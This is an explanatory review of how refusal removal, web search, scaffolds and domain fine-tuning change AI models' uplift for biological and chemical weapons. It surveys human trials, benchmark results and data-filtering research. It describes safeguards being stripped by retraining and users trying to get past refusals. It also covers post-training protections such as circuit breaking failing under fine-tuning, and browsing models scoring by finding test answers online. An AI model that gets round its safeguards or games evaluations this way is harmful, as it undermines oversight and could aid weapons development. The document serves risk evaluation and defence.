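# How tool access and fine-tuning change AI uplift for biological and chemical weapons

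## What uplift means and why a model can become more useful after it is tested

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text that includes scientific papers and textbooks. They can explain laboratory methods, suggest why an experiment failed and help plan research. Most of this help is useful in medicine and industry, but some of it would also help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recounts that a 2023 White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to such weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

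Evaluators test a particular version of a model, with or without web access and with its refusals in place or switched off, but people then use it in other configurations. Post-release gain is the difference between the model's performance in tests before release and its performance with tools or training added later. The size of this gain depends partly on elicitation, which is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or training. More elicitation before release leaves less improvement for others to find afterward.

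### Uplift, test scores and the chance of an attack

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. The baseline is usually the internet alone, because that is the most accessible alternative, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends this choice. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

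Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose writing uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working without it. A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold gain. If people score zero alone but above zero with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. They also want every study to test the model alone, to show whether the human contributes anything or merely passes on the model's answer. There is no settled view of how large a ratio should cause alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes a developer's threshold that depends on "material uplift" without specifying what counts as material.

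A figure for uplift means little without its baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's own open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and retrain it and nobody can undo the release.) The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, a ratio above 16, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and a single Kimi user supplied about 85% of that group's points. The comparison helps show whether Beam adds to what people could already download. It does not measure uplift over the internet, because no group worked with the internet alone, although so many zeros suggest that any such uplift was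 small for people this inexperienced.

The same report shows why a model's own test score is different from the uplift it provides. Beam answered 61% of questions correctly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. This was the highest score among 13 models. SecureBio, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that 31% is already better than the median specialist answering questions in their own area. Yet nine of the ten novices with access to Beam scored zero. A novice has to know what to ask for, notice when an answer is wrong and put the pieces in order, and the model's score doesn't measure those skills. Refusals may also explain part of the gap, since Reflection AI found in a separate test that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests.

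Uplift is also distinct from the probability of an attack, which depends on how many people want to carry one out and what other obstacles they face. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and that the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Many people have had the skill but no motive for decades, so the concern is that a model could help motivated people who lack the skill. Uplift measures how much a model makes up for that lack of skill, but not how many such people exist.

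### Question sets, troubleshooting tests and human trials

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. For example, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing alone earns about 25%. Evaluators can run the same set on a dozen models and compare the results directly. Developers report results on public question sets more than on any other biological evaluation. But models soon reach the top of the scale, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls the implications for real risk uncertain.

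Troubleshooting tests come closer to laboratory work. Each question describes a procedure or an experiment that went wrong, and the model has to find the fault. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks all the true ones and no others. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions; Reflection AI measured 52% for Beam. These tests aim at tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or watching. Anthropic gives the example of an experienced worker who can recognize from subtle visual cues when a reaction is ready. A written test can cover only the part of this knowledge that experts have managed to put into words, and even a perfect score doesn't show whether a reader could act on the advice.

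Human trials measure uplift directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes them as controlled studies in which organisers assign people to work with either the model or existing tools, then compare what the groups achieve. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. The participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical errors. Most such trials end with a written document, and only a few have participants do laboratory work.

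Almost all of this is proxy evaluation, meaning tests on harmless tasks that evaluators believe need the same skills as harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers substitute work such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria because a realistic trial could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and its published results could help someone who wants to cause harm. Few studies have tested whether performance on the substitute predicts performance on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before anyone relies on a proxy, performance on it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks that were not used to build the prediction. Results also transfer poorly from one weapon to another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers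 a single model, for which uplift was most worrying for radiological weapons and smallest for biological ones.

### An early measurement: GPT-4 against the internet

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows what an uplift figure looks like and how much it depends on the trial's set-up. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five research tasks, one for each stage from having an idea to releasing an agent, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which had been produced with GPT-4's help.

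Accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Completeness, the amount of necessary detail, rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. Neither group worked faster. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in access to information.

That is weaker than a finding of no effect. With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large differences, and the analysts used a stricter threshold for significance because they were making many comparisons. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should reverse the usual statistical priorities and guard more against missing a real effect than against false alarms, because overlooking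 a dangerous model does more harm. They ask for samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 also does not show that experts gain more than students, because the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of using a less restricted model. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, against 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated than the organisers had intended.

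For security reasons, GPT-4 also ran without browsing or data-analysis tools, which OpenAI acknowledged "could non-trivially improve the usefulness" of the model for the tasks. The published figures therefore come from a different configuration than the product many customers were already using.

### Four changes that can follow a test

Refusal removal is further training that makes a model answer requests it was trained to decline. It gives users access to information the model already contains, even if it adds no new information. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before its release. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while scores on a general science benchmark held steady.

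Such a change can look like a large gain in ability. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline. Anyone who compared only those two scores would credit the training with knowledge the model already had. Wallace and colleagues avoided this mistake by building a version without refusals and reporting its results separately.

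Retrieval means giving a model documents it has not memorised, including work published after its training ended, through web search or literature databases. A person in an internet-only control group could in principle have found the same documents, so retrieval contributes to uplift by finding, reading and combining them. People other than the model's developer can add retrieval. The search company Perplexity appears to have built its Deep Research product by adding browsing to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Wallace and colleagues used that product to estimate how much browsing helps an open model.

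A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that lets it call tools, keep notes, check its work and act over many steps. Reflection AI asked Beam its biology questions in a single turn with no tools. For a DNA-design task, it gave the same model, with unchanged parameters, a programming environment and up to 800 messages and two and a half hours for each attempt, so the model could correct early errors.

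Domain fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on material or tasks from one field, and it adds skill. It is the most demanding of the four. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and spends millions of dollars on computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They say that assembling some of the training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A group that fine-tunes a model for ordinary biology may also make it better at weapons work without meaning to. Developers hope to prevent such gains by removing dangerous knowledge before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests to confirm that this knowledge cannot easily be trained back in.

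Who can make each change depends on who holds the parameters.

| Change | What it adds | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Permission | Anyone able to retrain the model; others can download a retrained copy | The developer; outsiders can only look for prompts that get past the refusals |
| Retrieval | Information | Anyone running the model | The developer, or a customer who connects a document source |
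| Scaffold | Persistence | Anyone able to write or install the software | The developer, or a customer whose own software can call the model |
| Domain fine-tuning | Skill | Groups with data, expertise and computing power | The developer, or a customer where the developer offers a training service |

Ordinary users can therefore use retrieval and scaffolds with both closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic, block dangerous answers and close accounts, but a developer cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines.

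### Novices, trained individuals and well-resourced groups

A novice has no training in the relevant science. A trained individual has a degree and some laboratory experience, and a well-resourced group has several people, money, equipment and perhaps its own software engineers. Developers' thresholds mostly concern novices because there are so many of them. Bengio and colleagues describe an open debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient.

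Novices have the most to learn from a model but are the least able to tell a good answer from a confident wrong one. Trained people need less help but are better at asking for it. In the GPT-4 trial, experts asked the model more detailed questions than students did. Which group gains more depends largely on how far tacit knowledge holds beginners back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a dispute on this point, in which some analysts argue that the barrier is overstated.

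The same addition can help different people in different ways. Specialised biological software, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, has long been free to use but hard to understand. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in one such database and could make little of the result. A scaffold that lets a language model run this software and explain the output in plain words would make the software usable for a novice and save a specialist some time. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible such links make these tools in practice.

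If a capable group modifies a model and publishes it, novices can benefit from changes they could not have made themselves. Retraining gpt-oss took a team of specialists, but using a retrained model requires only a download, and Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models are already public.

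## The argument that weapons work gains less from tools than software work does

Retrieval, scaffolds and further training could plausibly help less with biological and chemical weapons work than with programming. Nearly all of a programmer's obstacles are on the computer, where a model with tools can work on them. Someone trying to make a weapon also has to handle physical materials, which better software doesn't do for them. Judging this argument requires a way to sort tasks by their main obstacle.

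### Three kinds of task

In a knowledge-bound task, the main obstacle is knowing or finding the right information, such as the temperature at which an enzyme works best. In a wet-lab-bound task, such as keeping human cells alive for several weeks, the main obstacle is physical laboratory work, including skill, materials, equipment and time. An agentic software task is a long task that a model carries out entirely on a computer, where it acts, receives the result and tries again. A typical example is fixing a fault in a large program and rerunning its tests.

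A task about lab work can still be knowledge-bound. A scientist whose experiment failed has a wet-lab-bound task, but answering a written question about the failure takes only information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that models might do well on such questions because they can keep many scattered details in mind. People need years of experience to connect those details, he said, which is why they call the knowledge tacit. Epoch AI separates out "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice, which multiple-choice tests generally miss. A tool that raises a model's troubleshooting score has therefore improved its performance on a knowledge-bound task.

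Designing a protein with specialised programs is harder to classify. A model can run the design program, read the output, change the input and run it again, so this is an agentic software task even though its subject is biology. But the feedback is weaker than in ordinary programming, where tests run the actual program. A design program only predicts how the molecule will behave. Someone has to make the molecule to check the prediction, and at that point the work becomes wet-lab-bound.

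Weapons work can include all three kinds of task, so an argument about physical obstacles can't show that every part of weapons work gains less from tools than software work does.

### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Tools help only with what a model lacks.
2. Strong models already hold most of the published knowledge.
3. Tools supply no hands, materials or laboratory time.
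4. In software, a model can act, see the result and retry cheaply, so scaffolds raise its reliability at every step.

If strong models already have most of the published knowledge, tools can add little to tasks limited by knowledge. If tools also supply nothing physical, they can add little to tasks limited by lab work. On this argument, software work gains more from tools because failed attempts are easy to retry.

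The conclusion concerns only what tools add. A model that already contains most of the published knowledge could still give a novice a large uplift without a search engine.

### What a strong model lacks

Tools may help with more than what a model lacks, because a model can hold a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training, improved factual recall without adding new facts. The model already gave the correct answers on rare occasions, and the training made them common. This works only for facts that the model occasionally gets right.

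This is the best objection to the premise, because it shows that an addition can help a model without supplying anything the model lacks. A defender can reply that a model may also lack reliable access to the knowledge it holds. That reply preserves the premise but makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, since strong models would then have to both hold the published knowledge and produce it reliably.

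Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models held 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test whether a model held a fact, they showed it the original passage up to just before the fact and checked whether it could continue correctly. To test recall, they asked about the fact in different wordings and in both directions, for example which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without first working through intermediate steps. With such steps, which developers call thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they held but could not recall directly.

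The premise about published knowledge therefore seems right about what models store but too strong about how well they use it. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models held rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, so a search tool could supply a rare fact that the model already held but failed to recall. The storage figure may also not carry over to laboratory science, because developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training, and a detail from an obscure methods paper may appear far less often in the training data. Retrieval might also restore hazardous knowledge that developers removed before release.

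Two experiments could distinguish these possibilities. In the first, evaluators would collect specialist questions that a strong model never answers correctly, even with many attempts and time to think, and then let it search. If the model could then answer a large share of them, it had probably been missing much published knowledge. In the second, evaluators would add a scaffold that brings in no new documents and use questions whose answers the model demonstrably holds. A large improvement would count against the claim that tools help only with knowledge the model lacks.

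### Hands, materials and laboratory time

The argument depends mostly on the premise that tools supply nothing physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to information is one part of a longer process, and that no harm follows until someone physically tests and releases a biological agent.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, supports this argument with the history of state weapons programmes. A Soviet institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent extensive written protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to achieve production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the method to the site took further years of testing.

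She argues that AI-generated instructions, like those protocols, contain only what someone can put into words, and that even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment, materials and conditions. Some knowledge also belongs to a team as a whole and disappears when the team breaks up. Abi Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes muscle memory and sense memory that people learn from hands-on mentors. On this view, search and scaffolds would produce better text without removing the main obstacle.

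Brent and McKelvey give the best objection in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety assessments assume, because a model can describe much of what a technical project needs. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they split tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who learned enough from online sources to build a bomb.

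Breivik's case shows that written information and persistence can sometimes replace formal training. But he had no AI model, so his case is not evidence that a model helps more than the internet alone. It also involved chemistry rather than living organisms. Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about how much laboratory skill people can express in words. She thinks some of it is unconscious even in the people who have it, so a project that obtained every describable part would still lack some of the skill.

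Another objection concerns the obstacles posed by materials and equipment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) notes that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken these obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge can help a person get past them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing. If a scaffold could send instructions to a commercial laboratory where robots carried them out, the tool would in effect do the physical work too. Such "cloud labs" exist, but Transformer reports that many bioengineering tasks remain too complex to automate fully. Epoch AI points out that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, and that what they lack may be information.

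The most direct test of the premise would compare three groups of novices in the same laboratory: one with the internet, one with a model, and one with the same model plus tools. If the group with tools completed much more physical work than the group with the model alone, that would count strongly against the premise. Existing trials mostly compare novices who use a model with novices who use the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, for instance, found no significant difference in how many novices completed all its core tasks. That result is evidence about the value of the models, but only indirect evidence about the value of adding tools to them.

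### Cheap retries in software

The claim about software has a simple mathematical basis. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step of a task correctly with probability p. If every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, then the chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the model can complete at that rate:

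t = ln(s) / ln(p)

In a hypothetical software task with 20 steps, a model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If a scaffold lets the model run tests after each step, and the model finds and fixes 70% of its errors, its reliability per step rises to 97% and its chance of finishing rises to about 54%. The longest task it can finish about half the time grows from 6 or 7 steps to about 23.

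Real models don't satisfy the assumptions behind this calculation. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple adding task with all the information and instructions they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made next. When errors lead to further errors in this way, models do worse on long tasks than the formula predicts. Models that worked through intermediate steps before answering largely avoided the problem. Self-correction improves results relative to the formula, because a model that can repair an early mistake no longer fails the whole task over it.

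A stronger objection is that quick retries help only when errors can be detected. A program can run without crashing and still give a subtly wrong answer that is hard to notice. Retrying may even make the work worse if the model optimises it for a bad test. Software tasks without reliable checks therefore resemble protein design, where the model can repeat the work quickly but gets only predicted results.

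Comparing tasks of different lengths would test the premise. If a scaffold raises reliability at every step, the ratio of the success rate with it to the success rate without it should grow as tasks get longer. A flat ratio would suggest that the scaffold helps in some other way, perhaps by giving the model a better start.

### A laboratory project is also a chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a series of steps that all have to succeed. A second invented example shows why this structure seems to limit the value of better information. Suppose that a project has three stages: planning, laboratory work and everything that follows. Their chances of success are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, each conditional on the earlier stages having worked. The whole project then succeeds 6% of the time:

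0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06

If a tool raises the chance of success in planning from 0.5 to 0.8, the whole project succeeds 9.6% of the time. Even perfect planning would raise that only to 12%, because the later stages still fail as often as before. The same 30-point improvement would help more in the laboratory stage, since going from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the overall chance. This fits a result in *Who Should We Fear More*: when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on what people can achieve.

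The three-stage example favours the argument because it assumes that the tool helps with only one stage. Bench work involves many steps of measuring, mixing, waiting and checking, and better advice might improve many of them. Adding ten percentage points to every stage gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%, the same as perfect planning alone. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that many of the experts he interviewed saw no single technical step that would block every attempt. He notes that removing more than one barrier can have a multiplying effect.

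The arithmetic of the software example could apply in the laboratory too. If a procedure has 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance of finishing is 12%. If good advice raises half of the steps to 97%, while the other half depend on manual skill and stay at 90%, the chance rises to about 26%. That is well short of the 54% in the software example, but still more than double the chance without advice.

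Gains compound more slowly in the laboratory because errors take longer to find and repair. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day exercise in which the first two days generally ended with cells incubating overnight. A participant could not rerun such a step in seconds, as a programmer reruns a test. A failed attempt can also use up materials. The gains from advice that prevents errors could therefore compound in the laboratory much as they do in software, but advice that depends on repeated trial and error would be slower and more expensive to use.

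Given this objection, the argument depends on how many laboratory steps advice can improve and by how much, which is an empirical question. If novices with better tools did better on most steps and their advantage grew over a long procedure, the argument's contrast with software work would largely disappear.

### Why "gains less" depends on the measure

Even a clean experiment would not settle whether weapons work gains less from tools than software work does unless people agreed on how to measure a gain. Suppose a tool raises a model's score on one test from 40 to 55 out of 100, and on another from 80 to 88. The first gain is larger in points, but the second is larger as a share of headroom, the distance between the score without the tool and the highest score the test allows. The tool closed 15 of 60 points (25%) on the first test and 8 of 20 (40%) on the second.

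| Measure of the gain | From 40 to 55 | From 80 to 88 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Percentage points | 15 | 8 |
| New score divided by old score | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Share of headroom closed | 25% | 40% |
| New odds divided by old odds | 1.83 | 1.83 |

The last row uses odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. By that measure the two gains are equal. Someone comparing a biology test on which models already score 80 with a software test on which they score 40 could therefore conclude from the same data that biology gains less, more or the same amount, depending on the measure.

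Strong models already score near the top of many public biology tests, so a small gain from tools on those tests is weak evidence that tools add little to weapons work.

Ratios also have limits as a measure, because the baseline score can cap how large they get. Epoch AI examined an Anthropic trial in which people with only the internet scored 25%. The trial's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. If scoring stopped at 100%, the largest possible ratio was four, and no model could have reached the threshold.

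Human trials have the same problem when the task is too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues explain that if most of the control group can complete the task, the trial has little room to detect uplift even when it occurs. The task can also be too hard. If a project succeeds only when every stage does, few people in either group finish, and Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can then change the result. Measuring individual stages gives more precise information, but a gain at one stage may barely raise the chance of completing the whole project.

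A serious increase in the risk of a rare disaster can look negligible when measured in percentage points. Righetti considers a hypothetical AI system that enables an additional 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The increase is less than one percentage point, but it makes the risk nearly seven times as high and, by his estimate, adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Both probabilities have wide ranges that rest heavily on judgement.

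## What web search and literature tools add

Web search is the easiest addition for most people to use, since many chatbots already include it. Measuring its effect also helps test the premise that strong models already hold most of the published knowledge. If they do, they should do almost as well on biology tests without search as with it.

### How search changes an answer

Without search, a model answers from what it learned in training, which ended on some date in the past. With search, it goes through four steps:

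1. It turns the user's request into search queries.
2. It chooses which results to open, usually from their titles and a few lines of text.
3. It reads the chosen pages, which the software adds to its context, the text it can draw on directly while writing.
4. It combines what it has read with what it learned in training and writes an answer.

A page may suggest a better query, so a model can repeat the first three steps many times. Developers train models to do this. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI released in February 2025, runs on an early version of its o3 model. OpenAI trained the model to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, according to the company's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Another model graded its work, using known answers for some tasks and marking guides for more open-ended ones.

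Search can help a model find information that exists in writing. Suppose a biologist asks how to store a particular commercial enzyme. Search can supply the right temperature if the model never learned it, or correct an outdated answer if the manufacturer changed its advice last year. If the answer depends on one paper about the enzyme and another about the liquid it is stored in, search can find both for the model to combine.

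Search helps much less when the sources disagree. If two papers recommend different temperatures, the model still has to judge which experiment was better or closer to the user's conditions. Search also can't find what nobody has written down, which includes most manual skill.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives some evidence that errors remain when a model can search. ChatGPT agent is a later product that can browse the web and operate a computer. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had its refusals removed. They found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that it still gave wrong details even though it could browse at any time. These errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

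Newer models may be better at weighing sources. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in April 2026 and noted strong scientific reasoning, including the synthesis of conflicting literature. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* still mentions "limitations in judgement and perspective".

### Scores with and without browsing

The most direct way to measure the value of search is to give one model the same test with and without browsing. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* includes four such comparisons in biology. The open-ended version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. Each presents a published laboratory method with an error added and describes the bad result, and the model must explain how to fix the procedure. BioLP-Bench has 800 short-answer troubleshooting questions based on 11 methods. OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has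 multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. The fourth test uses 1,520 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark.

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing | Gain in points | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 27% | 28% | 1 | 1% |
| BioLP-Bench | not stated | not stated | 2 | unknown |
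| Tacit knowledge | 68% | 72% | 4 | 13% |
| WMDP biology | 87% | 90% | 3 | 23% |

OpenAI lists the tacit knowledge scores in the opposite order from the one shown here, which would mean that browsing lowered them. But it also reports a 4% gain from browsing, so its order is probably a mistake. The 87% for WMDP is 90% minus the reported three-point gain.

The ProtocolQA result is the most informative about what tools add. The model already scored 87% on WMDP, which left little room for improvement. It scored only 27% on ProtocolQA, where the median expert scored 42%, yet browsing added about one more correct answer. Finding the fault in an experiment seems to depend more on reasoning about the procedure than on looking up facts. However, the test is small enough that each score has a margin of error of about eight points if its questions are treated as a random sample, so it could have missed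 a gain of several points from browsing.

Refusals also complicate these comparisons. At least three of the four pairs of scores come from OpenAI's released version of deep research, which had safety training. That version refused every long-form question about creating biological threats and scored zero on the physical steps, while a research version without the extra safety training scored above 20% in every category. Scores from a model that refuses some questions may not show what search would add without the refusals.

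For some comparisons of performance with and without browsing, OpenAI published only one of the two scores. With browsing, the released model scored 55% on 350 virology questions with images, and the research version scored 62%. OpenAI writes that browsing improved performance on these questions because the model found useful information, though not the answers themselves. The written results include no score without browsing. The seven-point difference between the two versions is larger than any gain from browsing in the table.

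Later system cards give fewer of these figures. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reports "some uplift from browsing" on the tacit knowledge test but doesn't say how much. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI discusses seven biology and chemistry tests but gives no scores both with and without browsing for any of them. Reflection AI's report on Beam doesn't include this comparison either, since the model answered its biology questions without tools. The best numerical comparison is therefore more than a year old and comes from a single model.

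### When the test's answers are online

A browsing model can also raise its score by finding the answers to the test. Evaluators call this contamination, and OpenAI's most detailed example comes from computer security. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each university-level exercise, deep research solved 55% without browsing and 91% with it. OpenAI then found that in many attempts the model had come across crucial steps, or the hidden text itself, in solutions posted online.

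With those attempts removed, the success rate with browsing, now counted per attempt, fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level exercises and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. The lower scores were within the margin of error of the scores without browsing, and OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gain came from contamination.

Contamination has also inflated biology scores. OpenAI originally reported that o3, with browsing and without refusals, scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert's 42%. After further work to remove contamination, OpenAI published a lower figure and noted that every model it tested scored below the median expert.

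OpenAI's remedies include blocking sites that contain test answers, using automated classifiers to estimate the effect of contamination, and writing new tests that never appear online. Without blocking, a model working on a ProtocolQA question could open the original method and spot the added error by comparison, with little understanding of the biology, so its score would overstate its troubleshooting skill. But blocking can make the measured gain too small, because it removes help that real users have. Epoch AI points out that a real attacker could open the correct method too. Blocking a public collection of laboratory methods such as protocols.io would also remove many pages unrelated to the test.

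Evaluators who want to know what the model can work out for itself get a better estimate by blocking the site, while those who want to know what a user could obtain through the model get a better estimate by leaving it open. The score with the site open can still overstate uplift, because people with only internet access could open the site too.

Tests made of questions whose answers are not online have a different bias, because they leave out the questions that search is best at answering. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test in their own specialities, even with internet access. For a newer test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write down 52 procedures they had used themselves and to alter several steps of any that came from a publication. Such tests prevent a model from copying answers, but a small gain from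 browsing on them partly results from the choice of questions.

Outdated or incorrect answer keys can also lower the scores of models that search the web. When OpenAI tested deep research on facts about people, the model was sometimes marked wrong for a correct, current answer because the answer key was old. On another set of general factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4%, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI found that the agent's more thorough research had sometimes exposed possible flaws in the grading, including questions on which Wikipedia may be wrong. Neither test concerns biology, but a biology test could penalise a model in the same way if a newer paper had corrected a finding that its answer key relied on.

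Contamination can also happen during training, which makes search look less useful than it is. OpenAI reasonably took the small differences on ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench as a sign that the model was not finding answers online. But both tests draw on published material, so the model might have learned some answers in training. Its score without browsing would then be too high, leaving search less to add. The published figures don't show which of these biases was largest, so the gains of one to four points are only rough estimates of what search adds.

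### Models that never learned the hazardous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch after filtering documents about potentially dangerous biology out of the training text. The filter used a list of keywords, and in one version a second model rechecked some of the flagged documents to keep harmless ones. The stricter, keyword-only version removed 8–9% of all documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they scored near chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others.

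The filtered models still scored low on the hazardous material after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on biology text related to the test for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

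O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. WMDP, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to create.

Supplying the information with the question was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. They asked for questions that experts could answer, that other people would find hard, and that would become trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in their context, which shows that filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to understand text about it.

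Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when it was given an abstract containing the answer. But no combination of safeguards worked when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

A developer therefore can't rely on data filtering to keep sensitive information from an open-weight model once someone gives it a search tool, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Filtering still limits what the model can provide offline and makes the user depend on what is published and findable. With a closed model, the developer also controls the search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users access.

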